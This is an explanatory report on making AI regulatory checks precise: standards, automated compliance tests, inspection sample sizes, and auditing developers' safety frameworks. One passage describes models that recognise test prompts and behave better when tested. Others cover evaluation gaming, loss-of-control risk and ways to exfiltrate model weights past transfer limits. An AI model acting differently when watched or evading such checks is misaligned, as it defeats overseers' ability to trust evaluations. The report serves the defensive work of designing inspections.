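A check can also be precise about the wrong thing. Before collecting data from a website or supplier, a company must sample the source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. An assessor later checks at least 10% of the company's sampling records to see whether it obeyed this rule. But the standard sets no minimum size for the company's sample, so a company could approve a large website after reading twenty pages and still have its records in order.

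It is also unclear how binding these checks are. The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is recommended, and Appendix B is "for reference". The main text includes the 90% pass mark for outputs and the 5% limit for data sources, but the 96% and 98% figures appear only in the appendix. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

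### Teaching to the test

A precise check lets a company find out whether it complies before an inspector arrives. If it fails the inspection, the company can repeat the check and challenge the result. A second inspector can also repeat the check, which makes it harder for the first to favor a company or punish one unfairly.

However, a company that knows what the test contains can prepare for the test instead of fixing the underlying problem. In one of the Standardization Administration of China's examples of good practice, a developer builds a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, uses it to improve the model, and then tests the model again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the standard doesn't require the developer to keep those questions separate from the ones that later determine whether the model passes. A model could learn acceptable answers to 2,000 familiar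 questions and still give a dangerous answer when a user words one differently.

The monthly updates help only if the new questions are different. A better safeguard is for the inspector to bring her own questions, covering the same risks in new words. If a model scores 97% on the company's question bank and 84% on hers, the company has probably trained it for the test. She has to keep her questions secret until the inspection, which makes it harder for the company to prepare a challenge to the results. The regulator could resolve this by publishing each set after use and writing a new one for the next inspection.

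### Europe's missing standards

The EU has binding duties for high-risk systems but few checks of this kind. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must review whether a technical standard accurately reflects the Act before the standard can carry the presumption of conformity.

The first standard to pass this review, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to organize and supervise its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite and not specific to any sector. An inspector can use such a standard to check whether a provider has a procedure for testing its hiring software, but she needs another source to determine what error rate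 is too high.

To save time, the standards bodies can let a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result in the consultation stage, an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so inspectors may have to work with a sentence that someone has already pointed out as ambiguous.

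Outsiders also find it difficult to follow how the committees make these choices. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Researchers at LIST and RISE, public research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, have tried to supply some of the missing detail. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) sort the duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, such as human oversight, robustness and record-keeping. They divide each into smaller requirements with methods for verifying them. They label each method as either a control, which concerns procedures and documents, or a test of how the system behaves, and note whether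 it applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product.

This shows an inspector where to look, but usually not what counts as a failure. Of the 66 methods in the mapping, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. Several of the tests check only whether the company has done its own testing. For example, the method for resistance to attacks is to examine whether the company conducts adversarial testing (trying to make the system fail), so a company could pass after running one weak attack.

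Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a reusable reference rather than a complete set of rules, so someone still has to finish the checks. One of their methods is to confirm that a human operator can take control of the system at any time. In a usable version, the inspector might choose three moments during a working day, have the operator on duty try to stop the system each time, and record a failure if it makes another decision more than five seconds after an attempt. These numbers are arbitrary, but they would let a second inspector carry out the same check.

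NIST's equivalent for AI is also unfinished. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt the agency's general catalog of security controls to AI. An overlay selects and adjusts the controls for one kind of use. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026, but it has not yet listed a finished overlay. It renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

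NIST plans five overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers' own security. They will deal with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they should be more useful for checking whether a thief could copy a model's weights than for checking whether it gives dangerous advice.

### Turning duties into automated tests

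Once a check has an exact pass mark, software can often carry it out. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) wrote 43 automated pass-or-fail tests for the AI Act's technical duties. Some run before a company releases a new version of its system, and others run while the system is in use. The software records each result with the article of the Act it relates to.

The Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness but gives no number, so Paul and Nandy make the provider declare one. They start from the pass rate that the provider claimed in its technical documentation and subtract the largest drop it says it can tolerate. They also set a minimum, taken from a published benchmark or standard:

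threshold = the higher of (minimum) and (claimed rate − tolerated drop)

Suppose the minimum is 90%, and a provider claims that its system resists 95% of test attacks but allows for a drop of three points. The system then has to resist at least 92%. If the provider allowed for a drop of ten points, the threshold would be the 90% minimum. The provider still has a lot of influence over the result, but its choices are on record, and an inspector can dispute them.

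The test for bias is less secure. The software sends the system the same request many times, changing only a detail such as the user's apparent age or income. It then measures eight features of the answers, such as how cautious they are and how strongly they recommend something. The system fails if any feature differs between groups by a statistically significant amount. But a real difference is less likely to reach significance in a small sample, so a company could pass by asking fewer questions. The check therefore needs to set a minimum number of questions.

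Paul and Nandy tried the tests on two systems that companies were already using. For an advice chatbot, the software found all eight problems that a team of lawyers and engineers had confirmed by hand. Staff spent 18 hours on the work instead of 72, including 14 hours reviewing the failures the software had flagged.

One of the eight problems was that every week the company rebuilt the collection of documents from which the chatbot drew its answers, without reassessing the risks. Over three of these rebuilds, the share of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The software detected the first rebuild because the collection's digital fingerprint had changed, while an annual audit could have missed it for months.

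For the second system, which wrote marketing text, the software matched all four manual findings. This is encouraging, but the trial covered only two systems, and the comparison can't reveal problems that both methods missed. Paul and Nandy also acknowledge that their tests rest on their own reading of the Act, whose meaning courts and regulators have not yet settled.

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) go further, arguing that manual checking won't keep up with systems that change constantly. They propose pairing a program that diagnoses violations with another that repairs them. They consider it worse to pass a system that breaks the law than to fail a lawful one, because nobody then repairs the unlawful system, while wrongly failing a lawful one mostly causes unnecessary work. The diagnosis should also name the faulty dataset and the provision it violates,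 since a single overall score, like the one in China's output test, wouldn't show what to fix.

To avoid false passes, the software needs complete, current and trustworthy information about the system, and much of that is hard to collect automatically. For example, a program can confirm that a human reviewer approved each decision, but the reviewer may have approved four hundred in an hour without reading them. A check could include the time spent on each decision if the engineers had built the system to record it.

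### What engineers think of the checks

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied how engineers respond to such demands at a startup that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. About ten people there work in development and related roles. The company's products aren't high-risk under the AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case that changed. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, which gave the study unusual access but also meant participants were answering a colleague.

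The researchers drew 14 requirements from the Act, on subjects from technical documentation to human oversight. In November 2025, eight members of the team worked on them in a 90-minute workshop. In three groups, they wrote down what they already did about each requirement and suggested what to do next. The whole team then placed the suggestions on a chart by likely impact and effort.

Some requirements matched what the engineers already wanted. They had been struggling to diagnose errors from customers' incomplete descriptions, so they welcomed the duty to keep logs and installed a monitoring tool that served both purposes. The company already met other requirements. For instance, it found that its existing design made clear to users that they were dealing with AI, so it only had to document this.

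The engineers saw little value in the requirements for technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance. All three fell in the chart's "Money Pit" corner, which meant high effort and low impact. The engineers rated the benefits of documentation beyond compliance as "negligible". They already looked for risks when they debugged and reviewed code, and they thought a formal process would mainly serve auditors.

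The Act's vagueness made this worse. One participant said the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". The team built on other companies' models and couldn't tell which data duties applied to it. The Act also promises small companies a simplified documentation form, but the form still wasn't available 18 months after enactment.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that engineers take a requirement seriously if it helps users or makes their own work easier, and treat it as box-ticking if it seems to help only an outside inspector. The workshop improved some attitudes, and one participant said that governance now seemed less of a "necessary evil". But seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time. The researchers followed one small, willing company for only eight weeks, and a large developer with a compliance department may behave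 differently.

Inspectors can't do without records that serve mainly to verify what a company did, though the engineers' view is understandable. But where a record that engineers use in their own work could answer the same question, the check should name that one. An engineer who relies on a log to find faults will probably notice when it stops working, while an architecture diagram that exists only for auditors can be wrong for a year before anyone notices.

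When a check has to rely on the auditors' document, the inspector can test whether anyone maintains it. She picks a significant change the company made to its system six months ago, finds the date in the engineers' own records, and looks for the change in the document. If it is missing, or someone added it the week before her visit, she should rely less on the rest of the document.

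## Deciding how many items to examine

A check has to specify how many items to examine as well as what to look for. Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that a data center still holds the 10,000 AI chips its owner declared. At five minutes per chip, checking them all would take one person about 21 weeks. She will probably check a sample instead. The right sample size depends on how small a violation she wants to catch and how often she is willing to miss one.

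### The smallest violation worth catching

The second choice is the detection probability, which is the chance that an inspection finds at least one violation if violations of a given size exist. In 1977, advisers to the IAEA recommended values for the detection probability, the significant quantity, the detection time and the false alarm rate. They called all four provisional, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Today the IAEA commonly plans its samples for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. Even 20% can be useful if inspectors return, because ten independent inspections would have about an 89% chance of detecting a continuing violation.

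Planners divide the smallest loss they want to detect by the amount in one item to find how many items a violation would have to involve. In an example from an IAEA technical manual, a fuel plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kilograms of uranium in each, and inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,500 kilograms. Someone stealing that much would have to empty at least 75 items, so the sample must be large enough to include at least one of those 75.

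There is no agreed "significant quantity" for chips, but an inspector could derive one from the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier (10^15 operations per second and 35%), one chip performs about 1.1 × 10^22 operations a year, so about 900 missing chips could reach the threshold within a year. An inspector worried about smaller projects, or about chips disappearing a few at a time, might set the quantity at 100 or 10 instead.

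### Computing the sample

Let N be the number of chips on the list, d the number missing, and b the accepted chance of overlooking them all. The inspector picks n entries from the list at random and looks for those chips. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being among her picks, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d escape is roughly that number multiplied by itself d times. Setting it equal to b and solving for n gives the sample size:

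(1 − n/N)^d = b

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

This formula is slightly too cautious. If one missing chip escapes the sample, the others are slightly more likely to be in it, so the real chance of overlooking them all is a little below b. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the error was tiny for nuclear inspections, and that the formula never added more than three unnecessary checks.

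For a detection probability of 95%, b is 0.05. If 100 of the 10,000 chips are missing, the formula gives 295.1, so the inspector needs to examine 296 chips. If only 10 are missing, she needs to examine 2,589.

| Detection probability | 900 chips missing | 100 missing | 10 missing | 1 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 checks | 23 | 221 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 8 | 70 | 670 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 26 | 228 | 2,057 | 9,000 |
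| 95% | 34 | 296 | 2,589 | 9,500 |
| 99% | 52 | 451 | 3,691 | 9,900 |

The size of the violation affects the number of checks much more here than the detection probability does. If 100 chips are missing, raising the probability from 90% to 95% takes 68 more checks. Keeping the probability at 95% but looking for 10 missing chips instead of 100 takes nearly 2,300 more.

The total number of chips matters only if the inspector defines the violation as a fixed number of missing chips. In a data center with 100,000 chips, she needs 300 checks to detect that 1% are missing, almost the same as before. But if she still wants to detect 100 missing chips, she needs 2,952 checks.

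A rule-writer who sets the sample as a fixed percentage ignores all this. For example, assessors using the Standardization Administration of China's standard check at least 10% of a company's records of buying training data for valid contracts. If a company made 50 purchases and five had no contract, an assessor who read the minimum of five records would miss all five bad purchases 58% of the time. At a company with 5,000 purchases and the same share without contracts, she would read 500 records and almost certainly find some. Rule-writers can spot this problem by calculating the chance of detection at a small company before they set the percentage.

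### What the formula assumes

The inspector must choose items at random, with every item on the list equally likely to be chosen. If she checks the nearest racks, or lets the host suggest some, the formula no longer applies. The list must also be complete, because a sample drawn from it cannot include a chip that nobody declared.

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognizes every bad item she selects. If her test misses a dummy chip half the time, 296 checks have only about a 78% chance of detecting at least one of 100 dummies, and she needs roughly 590 checks to get back to 95%. She can measure how often her test misses dummies by having a colleague plant some and counting how many she finds.

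A test can also cause false alarms by rejecting good items. The IAEA's manual treats a single bad item in the sample as a detection, which keeps samples small. But if the test wrongly rejects one good chip in a hundred, 296 checks will produce about three false alarms. The inspector therefore needs a more careful second test before recording a finding.

A careful test is often too slow to use on every item in the sample. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, describes a compromise in which inspectors use a crude measurement on many items and more accurate ones on fewer. The crude measurement finds empty containers, while the accurate ones can find a container with only a little missing.

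A cheat can exploit the gaps between these measurements. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, modeled an invented but realistic uranium plant with 1,800 cylinders in three groups, of which inspectors measured 137. They assumed the cheat would choose the plan least likely to be detected. The best one they found was to nearly empty one cylinder of enriched uranium, which supplied about four-fifths of a significant quantity, and take the rest from the depleted uranium. The inspectors would detect this only 11.2% of the time. Planners who calculate a detection probability for each group separately can miss a plan that combines groups, so they should also calculate one for the whole site.

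Finally, items must stay where they are during the inspection. The IAEA warns of "borrowing", in which one plant lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. The agency can respond by inspecting both plants at the same time. A company with two data centers could try something similar with chips, but an inspector might notice if the same serial number turned up at both.

### Rare failures in behavior tests

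The same reasoning applies to a model's answers, except that there is no fixed stock of prompts to draw from. The formula for a very large population appears in the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for bank examiners:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Here C is the confidence level and p is the error rate the examiner wants to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of loans have an error, she needs 299 randomly chosen loans, all without errors. A tester who finds no failures can also use the formula in reverse, to find the highest failure rate consistent with that result. At 95% confidence, this rate is roughly three divided by the number of prompts.

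| Prompts, with no failures | Highest failure rate consistent with the result | Chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A model that passes 1,000 prompts without a failure could therefore still fail about three times in a thousand. At a million requests a day, that would be about 3,000 failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts would happen about 100 times a day, yet the test would miss it nine times out of ten.

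These figures also assume that the tester runs the test only once. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 prompts. If the developer runs 20 such tests with new prompts each time, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 64%. An inspector should ask for the results of every run and check the number of runs against the testing software's records. To prevent a similar abuse, the OCC forbids examiners to change the confidence level or the tolerated error rate after they have picked the sample.

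Pass rates are much better at measuring common problems. If 96% of 4,000 training items are acceptable, which is the minimum for the hand check in the Chinese standard, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

The true share is therefore probably between 95.4% and 96.6%. This range is precise enough for most purposes, but a dataset whose true share is 95.5% would still pass about 7% of the time.

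However, the same sample is too small to detect rare items reliably. Suppose that one item in 100,000 explains how to make a nerve agent. A dataset of a billion items would contain 10,000 of them, and a sample of 4,000 would miss them all 96% of the time. The standard's software check covers at least 10% of the data, so it would process about 1,000 of these items. But the software might not recognize them, and even if it did, they would be too few to bring the dataset below the 98% pass mark. For content this dangerous, the check needs a separate search of the whole dataset and a rule that a single confirmed item fails the dataset.

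### Test questions are not a sample of use

All these calculations treat the test prompts as a random sample of the prompts that matter, which they rarely are. The Chinese standard requires the question bank to contain at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These quotas ensure that the test covers every risk, but they aren't based on how often users ask about each one.

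The failure rate in a test can therefore be far from the rate in use. Suppose a model fails on 10% of provocative questions and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and one real request in a thousand is provocative. It will fail on about 0.02% of real requests, or one in 5,000, even though a test made up of provocative questions gives a failure rate of 10%. A test can also understate the rate in use, since users write long conversations and odd phrasings that no test-writer thought of. To estimate the rate in use, an inspector would have to draw real conversations at random from the company's records while protecting users' privacy.

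Quotas can also leave too few questions on each risk to support a separate conclusion about it. The OCC tells examiners who want separate conclusions about different groups of loans to treat each group as its own population and draw a full sample from it. By that rule, showing that a model fails on fewer than 1% of questions about each of the 31 risks would take 299 questions per risk, or 9,269 in all. In the earlier example of a test with about 25 questions on terrorism, even a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

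### When the company knows what is coming

If a company can predict the sample, it can make sure the sampled items are in order. An inspector who always checks every fifth rack, starting from the door, can't find chips missing from the other racks. She should instead pick items with a random number generator after the company has handed over its list, so that the company can't adjust the list to match her selection.

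A model that can tell it is being tested causes a similar problem, and a larger sample doesn't solve it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognized laboratory conditions and turned on the full pollution controls. More of the same laboratory tests would have given the same false result. If a model recognizes test prompts, for instance because they are tidier than real requests, 30,000 perfect answers show only how it behaves when tested. An inspector can send some of her prompts through ordinary customer accounts, mixed with routine requests, and compare the answers with those from the official test. If the model does clearly worse through the customer accounts, she shouldn't rely on the official result.

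Surprise visits make it harder for operators to predict when inspectors will come. The IAEA can carry out some routine inspections without notice, and others at short notice on random dates. At some nuclear fuel plants, the operator also submits its operating data in near real time, in what the agency calls "mailbox" declarations. The operator therefore commits to its figures before it knows whether inspectors will check them. An AI developer could submit its chip inventory or its list of training runs in the same way.

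The value of a random visit depends on how long the evidence lasts. If a violation leaves traces for 30 days, four visits on random dates in a year have about a 29% chance of falling within that period at least once. Twelve visits raise the chance to 64%. If the company must keep tamper-proof records for six months, four visits have about a 94% chance. A longer retention period may therefore be cheaper than more inspections, provided that the company records the evidence.

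### How bank examiners choose loan files

Bank examiners often don't choose loans at random. The Federal Reserve's *Examiner Loan Sampling Requirements* (2014), as revised in 2021, cover banks with at least $10 billion but less than $100 billion in assets. Examiners select some of the largest loans, some new ones, and some that are overdue or that the bank itself has marked as doubtful. They must also review a sample of loans to the bank's own insiders. The sample from each type of commercial loan under review must cover at least 10% of the money committed, and more if lending has grown unusually fast or the bank's own ratings are unreliable.

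The minimum is a share of the portfolio's dollar value, so examiners can meet it with few files. For example, twenty loans of $10 million each would cover 10% of a $2 billion portfolio. Focusing on large loans makes sense when a few of them could cause a bank to fail. An inspector of AI developers could similarly start with the largest training runs, the newest models and the systems that attract the most complaints.

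But she can't generalize from the result. In a hypothetical case from the OCC, examiners look for loans on which a bank should have stopped counting unpaid interest as income. They review 24 of 100 suspect loans, including all four in the riskiest categories, and find errors in those four and one other. Scaling up would suggest about 21 errors among the 100 loans, but the examiners have already reviewed every loan in the riskiest categories, so they can properly report only that they reviewed 24 loans and found five errors.

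Risk-based selection is also easier to predict. A bank that knows examiners read the largest files could hide its worst lending among medium-sized loans. An inspector can guard against this by adding a random sample of the remaining files and reporting the two results separately. If the random sample reveals serious problems that the targeted one missed, she is probably wrong about where the risk lies.

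Examiners also use their sample to test the bank's own judgment. The Federal Reserve tells them to treat a bank's internal risk ratings as less reliable if they downgrade 10% of the loans they review, or 5% by value. They may then enlarge the sample, and they should direct the bank to check its own ratings. Once examiners identify a problem, the OCC likewise expects the bank's own staff to find out how far it extends. An AI inspector who finds a few missing records could have the company search for the rest. The inspector could then draw a new random sample to see whether the search was thorough.

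## Checking a developer against its own safety framework

In most of the checks so far, a regulator or a standards committee decides what counts as a pass. In California, New York and the EU, however, each developer of the most powerful models writes its own safety framework, and the authorities can then hold it to what it wrote.

Scholars call this management-based regulation, which requires a company to study its own risks and plan what to do about them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast it with rules that prescribe a method or a result. The American check on root logins prescribes a method because it names the setting, while China's 90% pass mark for model outputs prescribes a result.

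### What the developer has to write

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), define "catastrophic risk" in nearly identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

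- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The EU's definition of "systemic risk" is broader and includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of the kinds listed above, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists large-scale manipulation among the risks that set the EU apart from the American laws.

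| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | On the developer's website; review at least once a year | The same | Ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model; unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days |
| Report on each new model | Public, by the time of release | The same | To the AI Office, by the time of release |
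| Changes to the framework | New text and reasons on the website within 30 days, if the change is material | The same | A list of changes with reasons, version number and date; copy to the AI Office within five business days |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
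| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

Both American laws limit the framework duty to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

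The framework must cover ten topics in both states, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while RAISE requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A statement such as "We take a risk-based approach to security" might satisfy SB 53's wording, but it would be hard to defend as a detailed description under RAISE.

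### Three questions about a framework

An inspector can ask whether the framework exists, whether the developer followed it, and whether it is good enough. All three sets of rules let an authority ask the first question. In California and New York, anyone can look for the ten topics on the developer's website. In the EU, the AI Office can look for the copy it should have received.

In both states, a developer that does not follow its own framework breaks the law, so the Attorney General can ask whether it did. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it rises to $3 million for repeat violations. But neither law sets up routine inspections. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.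 The EU's AI Office has stronger powers to demand documents and evaluate models, but the EU code is voluntary, so a provider that breaks its framework does not automatically breach the AI Act. Breaking it is evidence that the provider may have failed in the Act's own duties, such as ensuring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

Only the EU rules let an authority directly assess whether a framework is good enough, because the underlying EU duties concern the protection itself and not just the document. California's Attorney General can object to a missing topic or a materially false statement, but not to a weak promise that the developer keeps.

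New York nearly went further. The first text of RAISE, which Counsel Stack reproduces, required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended version, which the governor signed in March 2026, has neither requirement. Some legislators want to restore part of this. A New York State Senate bill of May 2026 would require minimum standards for frameworks. A New York State Assembly bill would have an outside verifier report on matters including whether the developer's public statements conflict with the verifier's findings.

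### Protecting model weights: one sentence and five checks

Suppose a developer has not yet released the example model from earlier, which has 400 billion parameters and a weights file of about 800 gigabytes. SB 53 requires its framework to describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". On theft, the framework contains this sentence:

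> Only people who need unreleased weights for their current work may have access to them. A manager and the security team approve each person's account in writing beforehand. No more than 50 gigabytes a day in total may leave the network that holds the weights. An outside firm tries to steal the weights at least once every 12 months.

An inspector could turn it into five checks.

| Check | What the inspector does | What passes |
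|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Watches an administrator export the list of people who can read the weights, and compares every name with the staff list | Every account belongs to a current employee whose job requires access |
| Approvals | Picks 54 of the 240 accounts at random and compares each approval with the date access began | All 54 have both approvals, dated before access began |
| Transfer limit | Reads the limits at the network's exits and has a technician try to send out 60 gigabytes of meaningless data | The limits add up to no more than 50 gigabytes a day, and the transfer stops there |
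| Intrusion test | Reads the outside firm's full report | The test took place in the past 12 months, and the testers tried to reach the weights |
| Interview | Picks an engineer at random from the account list and asks how she got access and how she would move the weights to another machine | Her answers match the records and reveal no unrecorded route |

The account list shows who could reach the weights through one system on one day. It would not show a second copy on a backup server with its own users, and an intruder using an employee's stolen password would appear as that employee. To look for other copies, the inspector can pick several recent jobs that ran the model and trace where each one loaded the weights from.

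The sample of approvals shows whether the company carries out its procedure. By the formula in the previous section, checking 54 of the 240 accounts gives at least a 95% chance of finding a missing approval if 12 accounts lack one. However, a signature doesn't show that the manager considered whether the person needed access, and forty approvals within two minutes would suggest that nobody considered it.

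The transfer test shows that the limit works on the route the technician tried (a later section covers whether a setting is in force everywhere). It doesn't test whether someone could carry out a disk, or show that 50 gigabytes a day is low enough. At that rate, a thief would need 16 days to copy the file. If she first compressed the weights from two bytes each to half a byte, which leaves many models usable, the file would shrink to 200 gigabytes and she would need only four days. The wording of the limit also matters, because if it allows 50 gigabytes per machine, 16 machines could send the full file in a day.

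The intrusion report shows what one team managed to do in the time it had. A clean report may mean good security or a weak test, so the inspector should read what the company allowed the testers to try. If the company ruled out posing as an employee, for example, the test reveals little about insiders. The report also doesn't show how the company would fare against a foreign intelligence service. The company promises in its framework to have its security tested but not to make repairs, so it could pass this check without fixing any of the weaknesses the testers found.

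The interview is the check most likely to reveal something nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that her team keeps a copy of the weights on another set of machines because it loads faster, and the inspector can then check those machines. But one engineer knows only part of the system, and she may be reluctant to criticize her employer. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer without those responsibilities may have to rely on older, more general laws.

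A developer could pass all five checks and still lose its weights, for instance to an engineer with proper approval who copies out the compressed file over four days. The company would have followed a framework that was too weak. The authorities might not hear about the theft, because under SB 53 and RAISE a theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, or falls under one of the other definitions. The EU code is stricter, since Samwald and colleagues include the theft of weights among the cybersecurity breaches that a signatory must report within five days.

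### Promises that nobody can break

Suppose the company's lawyers rewrite the sentence to read, "We maintain adequate controls on access to unreleased weights and limit outbound transfers where appropriate." The inspector can still export the account list, but she has no basis for judging whether 240 accounts, or even 2,400, are too many. If she finds no transfer limit, the company can reply that it didn't consider one appropriate. The new sentence also omits the intrusion test. The company's security may not have changed, but almost nothing she could find would count as a failure.

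She can check for this before the visit by trying to describe, for each sentence in the framework, a record that would show the company had broken it. Where she can't, she should ask for the internal document that tells staff what "adequate" means and use that as her standard. If the company has no such document, its engineers don't have a standard either.

SB 53 gives developers some reason to keep their commitments vague. A company risks a penalty if it promises a yearly intrusion test and misses one, but it takes almost no risk by promising to test "as appropriate."

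When a safety framework is unclear, people can disagree about whether the developer followed it, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog group The Midas Project, argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and that it believed this one could not (Fortune, 2026). The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

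OpenAI settled the rule's meaning in the same document that announced the release, when it had an obvious interest in how the rule was read. Its reading may well be what it had always meant, but an inspector would want older evidence, such as an internal memo or a decision about an earlier model, that staff already read the rule that way.

### Changing the framework

A developer can also rewrite a promise that it no longer wants to keep. In California and New York it doesn't need permission. If the change is "material", it has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the developer makes the first judgment about whether a change is material. Under this deadline, a company could change its framework on 1 June, release a model on 10 June and publish the change on 30 June, so an inspector who visited on 15 June would be working from the old text.

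Anthropic made a change of this kind in May 2025, before these laws applied. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it amended its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so that the ASL-3 security standard it was about to apply no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to systems that process the model weights. The standard kept its name, so someone who checked only whether Anthropic had met ASL-3 would not have noticed the change.

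To find such changes, the inspector saves a dated copy of the framework whenever she looks at it and uses software to mark every word that differs from the previous copy. In the weight example, she might find that "at least once every 12 months" had become "periodically", or that 50 gigabytes had become 500. She then compares the date of each change with the dates of the company's model releases, test results and incidents. If the intrusion test was due in March and the wording changed in April, she should ask whether the company had already missed the test. She should also judge each release by the version in force that day, so she needs the company's internal approval dates as well as its publication dates.

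A digital fingerprint of the file can show her that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks company policies, recorded a new fingerprint for the web page of OpenAI's framework between 2 and 4 September 2026. The change it described was in the links to related articles, where a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra had replaced an article about a security incident.

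### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet the new legal requirements, sorts models into risk tiers in four categories: cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tier for any of them. The Midas Project, which brought the complaint, needed only the framework and the safety reports to find the omission. The reports should have contained 12 tiers, one in each category for each of the three releases.

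OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It had assessed the later models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. The missing tiers are strong evidence of a gap in publication, though they don't prove that OpenAI never assigned any. SB 53 requires a public summary of the assessments made under a developer's safety framework, so an inspector should ask for the internal tier decisions and check that each one predates the release. The inspector could then tell whether OpenAI failed to disclose its decisions or ignored its own procedure.

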